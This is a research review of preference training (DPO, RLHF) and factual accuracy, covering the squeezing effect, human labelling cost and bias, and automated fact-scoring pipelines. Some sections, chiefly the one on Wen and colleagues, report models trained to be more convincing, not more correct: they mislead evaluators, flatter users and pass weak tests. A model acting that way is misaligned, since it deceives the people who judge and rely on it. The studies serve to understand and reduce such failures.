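Razin and colleagues found that displacement made chat models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even though they were training the models to refuse them. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, with a reward model breaking ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. These experiments don't show that factual training fails in the same way, but two true answers that differ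 only in style would form a similar pair.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) traced part of the fall in good answers' probability to training that lowers the probability of rejected answers. When an update penalises one token, it lowers that token's score and raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable of these therefore gets most of the increase. They call this the squeezing effect.

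Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and consider one update that penalises a single city:

| Next word | Before | After penalising Perth | After penalising Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| Canberra | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Melbourne | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Perth | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

These probabilities are invented, and the update to the scores has size 1. Perth starts at only 1%, yet penalising it almost halves the probability of the correct answer and strengthens the model's misconception that the answer is Sydney. Penalising Sydney raises the probability of every other city. An answer that the model is very unlikely to write is therefore a poor choice of rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for models that process images, where squeezing arises when the rejected answer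 is an "easy negative".

DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen answer. If Canberra were preferred to Perth, the upward and downward pushes would cancel for every other city, and the squeezing would vanish. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis, explains that the squeezing persists in practice because the pushes cancel only where both answers have the same preceding text. Once the answers diverge, each downward push acts in its own context. The upward pushes spread over many good answers, while the downward ones keep favouring whatever the model already makes most likely. In a small simulation with 16 tokens and random sequences, upward pushes alone flattened the model's predictions, while paired pushes made them more peaked.

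Ren and Sutherland also checked real models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, nearly every response they tracked lost probability, including scrambled sentences that were not in the training data. The exception was a sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position, which kept gaining probability. The squeezing gets stronger as training makes rejected answers less likely. Ren suggests that the resulting overconfidence contributes to the repetitive text that long DPO runs can produce.

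### A hypothesis about hallucination

The same experiments suggested how fine-tuning might increase one kind of hallucination, although the evidence comes from SFT rather than DPO. As a model trained on an answer to question A, paraphrases of that answer became more likely and then less likely. However, the probability of answering A with the training answer to a different question, B, kept rising, because the effect of training on B's example partly carried over to A.

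Ren and Sutherland therefore propose that a fine-tuned model may reuse facts or phrases from the answer to one question when answering another, particularly if the questions are similar. Ren gives the example of code that imports a function called "fscore" from the scikit-learn library, which has no function by that name, although the name could easily appear in forum posts about F1 scores. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment measured the probability of mismatched answers that the researchers supplied and did not count false claims in text that the models wrote.

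### Does the effect of one update last?

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) dispute how far the squeezing effect explains a whole training run. Negative learning is their term for any part of training that lowers the probability of selected outputs. They accept Ren and Sutherland's account of a single update, but argue that the parts of DPO that raise and lower probabilities interact as the model changes. Tracking probabilities shows only the combined effect of these parts.

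To separate the effects of the upward and downward parts of the update, they collected answers from the fully trained model, then calculated at earlier checkpoints whether each part alone would have made those answers more likely. With purely negative training, used to make a model forget material, the downward part steadily moved the model towards its final answers, as the squeezing account would suggest. With DPO, on new prompts of the same kind as the training data, the upward part accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers. On related prompts from another dataset, the downward part at first moved the model away from the final answers and only later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, it moved the model away from them throughout.

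Both parts were useful, even when they worked against the final answers. Removing the downward part early in DPO, or the upward part late, lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues then trained models while gradually shifting weight from the upward part to the downward part. An automated judge compared each model's answers with those of its SFT baseline, and these models won more often than those trained with standard DPO.

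This is consistent with the measured fall in the chosen answers' probability, but it weakens the claim that squeezing determines what the trained model writes. The method also uses the model's final answers as its reference, whether or not they are true, so it can't show which part of the update makes a model more accurate.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

In mathematics, when the probability of chosen answers falls, training is making known correct solutions less likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and added a term to the loss to counter it.

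Training started with Llama-2-70B-chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and a program checked the final answers against the answer key but did not check the steps. Correct solutions became chosen answers and incorrect ones became rejected answers, with ten pairs per problem and 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in total. The dataset's human-written solution was added to the correct ones so that even problems the model always got wrong could form pairs. Problems without an incorrect solution were excluded.

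The loss adds ordinary likelihood training on the chosen solution to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log p_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen solution in tokens, and Pang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1. The trained model then wrote new solutions for the next round, and also served as that round's reference model. Accuracy on the GSM8K test set, again scored by final answer, was as follows:

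| Training of Llama-2-70B-chat | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

These scores come from an old model, and the much smaller DeepSeekMath did better on the same test in the same year, but the comparison between methods is still useful. With the same pairs and starting model, adding the likelihood term raised the gain from 6 points to 17.5.

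The probability curves offer an explanation. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less likely during training, especially when the model had already been through SFT on them. With the likelihood term, they became more likely. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened in every case, so tracking only the gap would not have revealed this difference.

The extra likelihood term matters most once the model has learned to separate the chosen solution from the rejected one, because plain DPO then does little to keep the chosen solution's probability up. At the start of training, with $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO pushes the chosen solution up and the rejected one down with equal strength, 0.05 per unit of log-probability. For a solution of 100 tokens, the likelihood term adds only 0.01 to the upward push. By the time the margin reaches 4, DPO's own pushes have shrunk to about 0.002, while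 the likelihood term still adds 0.01.

By contrast, SFT on the chosen solutions raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, even though the model never trained on the rejected ones. This makes sense because the same model wrote both sets of solutions, and a wrong solution often shares its set-up, wording and most of its steps with a right one. In the example of the pens, training on "12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 90" also makes "12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 80" more likely, because nearly all the text is the same. Pang and colleagues suggest that SFT did worse because its loss had no term to lower the probability of wrong solutions.

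Later rounds helped more than extra data alone. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% accuracy, while a second round with newly written solutions gave 78.0%. The gain per round shrank from 17.5 points in the first to 0.5 in the fourth. The method also raised accuracy on two other benchmarks, from 77.8% to 86.7% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH.

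The results don't show that displacement caused DPO's weaker score. Adding the likelihood term also changes training in other ways, and plain DPO still improved accuracy while the chosen solutions were losing probability. A problem can have many correct solutions, so a model can become less likely to write a particular one and still get the answer right more often.

### What do the remedies cost?

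Adding a likelihood term is the simplest fix. It needs no new data, but like SFT it trains the model to imitate everything in the chosen answer, including any errors. Developers also have to tune the term's weight, and Pang and colleagues tried four values. In the refusal experiments, adding the term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but filtering the data raised the rate more.

Filtering discards most of the training data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length because the unadjusted score tends to flag pairs with long rejected answers. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Computing the scores takes only a single pass over the dataset, but throwing away at least 85% of the pairs is expensive, particularly if experts have labelled them. For factual and mathematical training,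 the discarded pairs might also include the near misses from which a model could learn the most.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, keep all the data and weaken the push against rejected answers. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the margin by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$m = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - f \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

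When lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one, a smaller factor $f$ better preserves the chosen answer's probability but separates the two answers less well. For typical data, $f$ has to stay below 1. At $f = 1.05$, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

With $f$ at 0.95, DPO-Shift had a perplexity of 4.5 on chosen answers from the UltraFeedback test set, compared with 19.0 for DPO. The same setting did not beat DPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores answers to conversation tasks out of 10. It scored 6.44 against DPO's 6.51 with Llama 3-8B, and both methods scored 6.88 with Qwen 2-7B. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, some with a factor that changed during training, and only two beat DPO on both models. In direct comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model consistently judged DPO-Shift's answers better than DPO's when $f$ was close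 to 1. However, it considered how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer as well as its general quality, which suits a method designed to keep the chosen answers likely.

Fresh samples help with the squeezing effect because the current model is fairly likely to give the rejected answers it has just generated, so penalising them does less damage to the probabilities of other answers. The developer has to keep generating answers and have a judge label them each time, which is easy with an answer key and expensive with human fact-checkers. Fresh samples alone do not prevent displacement. In the refusal experiments, each model had written its own pairs just before training, but the two answers were often too alike and displacement still occurred.

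Ren and Sutherland propose a substitute that takes less compute. They run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO starts penalizing them. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT picked the resulting model's answers over the usual pipeline's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 did so 60% of the time. Ren warns that DPO may not fully undo the harm of training on bad answers. This is a serious objection for factual work, because the SFT stage would teach the model to state falsehoods.

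Researchers are still looking for better versions of the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the total probability of the two answers in a pair, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimisation procedure to reduce squeezing.

### Does the trained model favour the chosen answer?

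*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tests whether a model trained with DPO gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which it does. This is a stricter test than a positive margin, which shows only that the chosen answer has become more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model.

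Four widely used models, some trained with DPO and some with RLHF, had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation set. These accuracies are low partly because longer answers have lower probabilities and judges tend to choose longer answers. Ranking answers by average probability per token gave accuracies of 53% to 54%, still barely above chance. A model trained perfectly on the raters' true preferences would typically have scored well over 90% without the per-token adjustment.

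Most of the ranking errors were already present in the reference models, and DPO rarely corrected them. Pythia-2.8B, trained on human preferences from HH-RLHF, had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. Correcting a ranking can require a large drop in loss. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ in log-probability, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall to 0.598 for a $c$ of 2, 0.313 for a $c$ of 10 and 0.049 for a $c$ of 30.

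Longer training can widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers. It did so in the 2026 measurements on GPT-2 Medium, but the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 61 units. The averages also don't show how many individual pairs the model ranked correctly.

A model with low ranking accuracy is not necessarily bad, because the pairs often contain text that it would hardly ever write. A model could also rank every pair correctly and still write poorly. Early in the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together. As the model moved further from the reference, its win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. A developer tracking only those two measures would have missed when the model's answers started to get worse.

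## Can people judge truth and logic well enough to train on?

Preference training can make a model's answers truer or better reasoned only if the labels depend on truth and reasoning. People can check facts and arguments fairly reliably when they have time, sources and a precise question. But most preference data records only which answer somebody liked more, and people like answers for many reasons other than correctness.

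### What does an overall preference record?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured which errors people penalise when they rate an answer as a whole. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, including false claims, misrepresentation of the request, self-contradiction, repetition and refusal to answer. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models, and the rest came from the source datasets.

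Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, and false claims and misrepresentations lowered it much less. The overall rating therefore partly reflects truth, but a developer who trains on it will mostly be training on other things. This training could even encourage a model to make things up, because when it doesn't know the answer, it will tend to lose fewer points by guessing than by declining.

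Asking about each type of error separately helps, but people find it hard to judge each one independently. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same models had written for a different request. These deserved poor marks for relevance, but there was no reason to expect them to contain more false claims. Crowdworkers still marked them as false more often, perhaps because a bad first impression affected how they judged the details.

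In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied which qualities people prefer in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

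Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. Because GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, the analysis can't show how people treated errors that GPT-4 missed.

A preference for agreement is harmful only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated cases where the user's claim was valid from cases where it wasn't. Their data came from HH-RLHF and two newer sources, Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, which has choices from people in five countries. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to label whether the user's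 claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On a test set, its labels matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All comparisons | User makes a valid factual claim | User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
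|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF thus comes from cases where agreeing was right, which weakens the simple claim that human labellers teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is a worse source, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even warranted agreement could mislead training, because if most users in the data are right, a model can learn to agree without learning to check whether the user is right.

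### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues suspected that tone affects whether people notice errors. They collected answers from five models with hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex language, and also without them. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of these to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a false claim, excluding refusals.

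| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found false claims three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the researchers found them half as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones. Preference labels based on the crowdworkers' judgements would therefore tend to reward assertive answers, even though the researchers found more errors in them.

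The researchers' figures rest on at most 60 answers per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers were not neutral, since they were checking their own hypothesis. Cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The evidence for a gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is much stronger. Even when the model had no instruction about style, the researchers found false claims almost five times as often.

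Lack of time is a likely reason. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 to look for every type of error in two answers. Their median pay exceeded £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on both answers together.

Assertive answers also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't establish that people reward assertiveness itself. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other tested models whose answers people rated equally highly. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many ways besides their use of RLHF.

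People can also fall for a well-argued falsehood. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to a user who believed one of the misconceptions. In each pair, one reply corrected the user and explained the mistake. The other agreed with the user, and was the reply a reward model scored as most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They weren't known to hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't easily explain their mistakes.

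The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices, had the same weakness. It scored the persuasive falsehood above the explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. Developers who write true answers as the chosen side of a pair should therefore explain them well, or a judge may prefer a false one.

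### What does careful checking cost?

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) show in *FActScore* what it takes for people to check facts properly. They measured the factual precision of biographies written by three AI systems. One group of people split each biography into single claims, an average of 26 to 41 per biography depending on the system. Another group checked each claim against Wikipedia. The checkers were freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, and they earned $15 to $25 an hour.

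Tian and colleagues report that this work takes about nine minutes per biography and costs about $2,000 for 505 biographies, or $4 each. Nine minutes is only 13 to 21 seconds per claim. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because biographies make specific claims that Wikipedia usually covers, so other subjects are likely to take longer.

Other projects' estimates of how long fact-checking takes vary widely. *MUCH* (2025), a test set for detecting hallucinations in several languages, puts human checking at roughly 350 claims an hour, or about ten seconds each. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), one person needed more than four hours to check a text of about 400 words and 20 sentences, or over 12 minutes per sentence. Finding evidence took most of that time, particularly on unfamiliar topics. The time needed to label a claim therefore depends heavily on whether the evidence is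 already available.

Checking a large preference dataset is expensive, even if each answer takes only the nine minutes and $4 needed to check a biography. A dataset of 60,000 pairs, a common size for public datasets, contains 120,000 answers if none repeats, so checking it would take 18,000 hours and cost $480,000. Checking several answers to the same prompt and then pairing them up is cheaper. Ten checked biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs, which can cut the cost from $8 to about 89 cents per pair, although these pairs teach the model about fewer subjects. Developers often use automated fact-checkers instead because of the expense.

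Even careful checkers disagree about some claims. Min and colleagues had two people check the same AI-written biographies, and the two agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which AI system wrote the biographies. The two annotators for *Truth in Contrast* (2026), who could search the web, agreed on 88% of 109 English claims from biographies.

Only about a fifth of the disagreements that Min and colleagues examined were plain mistakes. Most of the others arose because the claim was debatable. For example, Wikipedia lists Gerhard Fischer as an inventor and links him to the metal detector, but it also explains that somebody else invented one 50 years earlier. Two careful people can read that page and disagree about whether it supports the claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor".

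Disagreement over a tenth of the claims does much less harm to preference labels when the two responses differ widely in accuracy than when they are close. Suppose two biographies contain 30 claims each, and one checker finds 27 true claims in the first and 18 in the second. A second checker would have to reverse at least nine verdicts, all in the direction that narrows the gap, to make the biographies equal. If the counts were 23 and 21, two reversals would be enough.

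### Do more detailed labels help?

A single choice between two long answers doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected one. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark the faulty words in each answer and label the fault as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, a false or unverifiable claim, or missing information. Each question came with the passages needed to answer it, so nobody had to search for evidence, and "false" meant that the passages did not support the claim.

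Marking and correcting one answer took about six minutes. The same people took about as long to rank four answers to the same question, so marking covers fewer answers in the same time than ranking several at once. Two people rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed fairly well on whether a given sentence contained a false claim. They agreed on each type of error more often than on which answer was better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the clearer definitions.

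Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each type of fault. During reinforcement learning with PPO, the factual reward model scored each sentence as the language model finished it, so a wrong date lowered the score of its own sentence instead of counting against the whole answer. The total reward is a weighted sum of the three reward models' scores, so a developer can give truth more weight than completeness.

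The resulting model did better on all three kinds of error than models trained with SFT or with RLHF on overall preferences, in both human and automatic evaluation. The model was small and already old at the time, and it worked from supplied passages. The result is therefore good evidence that localised labels help when a model is given the relevant text, but weaker evidence that they help when it must answer from memory.

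A simpler option is to rate the whole answer separately on each quality. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, people rate each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can then build pairs from the correctness rating alone. The coherence rating is less useful for training reasoning than its name suggests. It covers consistency and clarity of expression rather than step coherence, and a proof can read smoothly while containing a step that doesn't follow. The first experiment by Hosking and colleagues also suggests that people may rate a generally poor answer as less correct than it is.

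People can also explain their choices, and the extra time this takes depends on how hard the choice was. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), which used summaries of Reddit posts, writing feedback took much longer than picking the better of two summaries, though less time than writing an ideal summary. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people judged harder material, long answers to demanding questions about a supplied document. Choosing between two answers took 419 seconds on average. When people also marked the good and bad passages and ticked reasons for each, the average rose to only 455 seconds, probably because they had to form these opinions anyway to choose.

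CH-Wang and colleagues turned each complaint into a preference pair. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that had written the answers, revised one criticised passage at a time, from the start of each answer to the end. Each revision became the chosen answer, and the version before it became the rejected one. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers.

They then trained the same model on these pairs and had people compare the results. On the Elo scale used for chess, the model trained on revisions scored 1634 and the one trained on ordinary choices between two answers scored 1465. That 169-point difference corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. A version trained on only 277 of the revisions scored 1620, so most of the gain did not come from having more pairs. The uncertainty is large because there were only 40 test prompts. The 95% interval for the 169-point difference runs from 4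 to 247 points.

This is a promising way to collect labels, but the people in the final test judged overall quality, so it is unknown whether the revisions made the model more truthful. For factual training, the reasons may be more useful than the revisions. A developer could keep only the pairs where someone objected to a false claim, which is impossible when the label records only the choice. Another problem is that the probabilities of near-identical answers tend to fall together. DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on the small revisions, and CH-Wang and colleagues used a different loss designed for similar pairs.

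### What does a model learn from judges it can fool?

Random labelling errors mostly slow training down, but systematic errors are more dangerous because training rewards the model for whatever causes them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more correct.

They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and had been through SFT. Wen and colleagues trained them further with PPO, using three different rewards:

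- a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments from the same kind of reading task;
- a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, also for the reading task;
- a check that a program passed two simple tests, which stood in for human judgement in the programming task.

People then evaluated outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

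| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. With the first reward, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, which is worse than chance.

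The trained models generally made their errors harder to notice. Their arguments were more coherent, and their programs were harder to read but passed simple tests. The evaluators remained careful, using their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained. They also spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

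An important limit of the experiment is that its programming reward used no human labels. Wen and colleagues instead used two simple tests, because their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This was a reasonable substitute, since the tests' verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Still, a model trained on two fixed tests may learn to pass easy tests without learning anything about people, so the result is better evidence about weak checks than about human preferences.

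The reading task has a more serious problem: the language model and the task's own reward model may both have lacked the passage that the evaluators consulted. Wen and colleagues list the language model's training input as the question and answer options, and the reward model's input as those plus the chosen answer and its argument. If these lists are complete, the language model would have had little chance of finding better evidence, and the reward model could not have caught invented evidence. A developer who supplied the passage might see a smaller effect.

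When Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness, meaning choosing the right answer or passing all the tests, correctness improved in both tasks. The evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell, and they accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the flawed rewards. This shows that the models and the algorithm could improve, and that the choice of reward made the difference. The result has limited practical use, though, because a developer who already has an answer key has little need of human judges.

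Giving judges more time or help might make human labels safer. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, yet acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. Unlimited time for labellers was evidently not enough, although the problem may be how the reward model learned from their judgements. The people who evaluated the finished model had only three minutes, and might have caught more errors with longer. Other researchers have helped judges by breaking tasks into parts, generating tests, or supplying model-written critiques and debates, but Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work had not tried the methods on subtle, misleading errors.

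Wen and colleagues did not test DPO, so it is also unclear how far their result carries over to it. Offline DPO gives a model less opportunity to discover new ways of fooling a judge, but if people chose the more convincing falsehood in some of the pairs, training will reinforce that falsehood directly. With online DPO, the model could search for a judge's weaknesses much as it does with PPO.

### Biases that all the judges share

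Hiring more labellers reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias they share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured how much of such a bias DPO passes on to a model. They added a signature to the end of each answer in a dataset and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured certain kinds of first name. The planted bias was about 1 in log-odds, so an average annotator comparing two otherwise equal answers would pick the one with the favoured name about 73% of the time. Before DPO, the models used the two kinds of name almost equally often. Afterwards, they gave the favoured kind a probability of at least 96%.

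DPO amplifies the bias because it treats every vote as evidence of quality, and a small $\beta$ magnifies any apparent reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the votes seem to imply an extra reward of 1 for the favoured answer, DPO's best solution multiplies that answer's odds by about 22,000. Training usually stops well before that point, but it moves towards it.

Real annotators had a similar effect. Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 judgements from 227 people, who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO raised the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and from 310 to 378 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The annotators favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as strongly as length, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used it. A bias in the labels therefore doesn't always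 appear in the model's outputs, and developers have to measure both.

The proposed remedy adds one number to the DPO loss for each annotator:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \theta_k (\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the usual margin, and $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias towards a trait the developer named in advance. The indicator $\delta_w$ is 1 if the chosen answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and $\delta_l$ is defined the same way for the rejected answer. Training estimates the biases along with the model's parameters.

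Suppose the trait is length and an annotator's bias is 1. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The adjusted loss lowers the weight to 0.27 if this annotator chose the long answer, since the bias already explains part of the choice, and raises it to 0.73 if they chose the short one, which must have been good enough to overcome the bias. Pairs with answers of similar length keep a weight of 0.5. The method removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names and about half of the extra length, with no clear loss of quality according to an automated judge.

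For factual training, the method could in principle correct for assertive wording if a program can identify assertive answers. Ferrara and colleagues tested only names, length and formatting, and did not measure whether the answers were true. They also proved a limit on any correction of this kind. If every annotator's bias towards a trait goes up by 1 and the true reward for the trait goes down by 1, the model predicts the same votes. The votes therefore show which annotators are more biased than others, but can't be used to separate a bias that everyone shares from a real difference in quality.

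If all labellers trust assertive answers too much, their votes will look the same as if assertive answers really were better. The developer needs evidence from outside the votes to tell which is the case. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased. For truth, experts could check a few hundred answers claim by claim, at a few dollars per answer, and the developer could use the results to correct a much larger set of cheap preferences. Nobody has yet shown that this works for factual errors.

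## How are preferences for factual accuracy built, and do they reduce errors?

Researchers have automated the labelling of preference pairs to avoid the cost of human fact-checking. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, software estimates how accurate each one is, and DPO trains the model towards the answers rated more accurate. Most published experiments report fewer false claims afterwards, though an independent comparison in 2026 found little benefit on a newer model. In many of the experiments, the software that labelled the training pairs also graded the results.

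### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Tian and colleagues set out the basic pipeline in 2023. The two tasks were writing short biographies of 355 well-known people and answering six questions about each of 200 medical conditions. Llama-1-7B, an early open model from Meta, wrote ten biographies of each person and six answers to each medical question. Software split every answer into single claims, scored the claims and averaged the scores. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher average became the chosen answer. They then ran SFT on all the answers, followed by DPO on the pairs.

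Ten biographies of one person make up to 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), so the training set of 296 people yielded up to 13,320 pairs without human labelling. Tian and colleagues kept the other 59 people for testing.

### Two ways to score a claim

An answer usually mixes true and false claims, so the pipeline has to separate them before scoring. GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris, is a flutist" contains claims about his birth year, birthplace and instrument, and only the birthplace is correct.

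One of the scorers was FActScore, which automates the claim-by-claim checking that Min and colleagues did with human fact-checkers. A small language model fine-tuned for fact-checking classifies each claim as supported or unsupported by the subject's Wikipedia article. The answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported, so the sentence about Ma scores one third. The score doesn't measure what the answer leaves out, and it requires a reliable reference text.

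The other scorer estimates whether a claim is true from how consistently the model answers a question about it. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times. A program groups the answers that match, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 17 of the 20 answers name the cello, the score is 0.85. The score also depends on how the question is worded. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might draw some answers about basketball, which would lower the score even if the model consistently names the cello when asked a clearer question.

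This works because language models tend to repeat the same answer when they are right and give varied answers when they are uncertain. It fails when a model repeats a misconception. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the scorer also measures how well the 20 answers agree with each other, not whether they agree with the claim. If the model answers "cello" 17 times out of 20, the false claim that Ma plays the flute scores 0.85, the same as the true claim that he plays the cello. The scorer therefore rewards an answer for staying on topics where the model's answers are consistent, even when it gets the details wrong.

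### Results on biographies and medical questions

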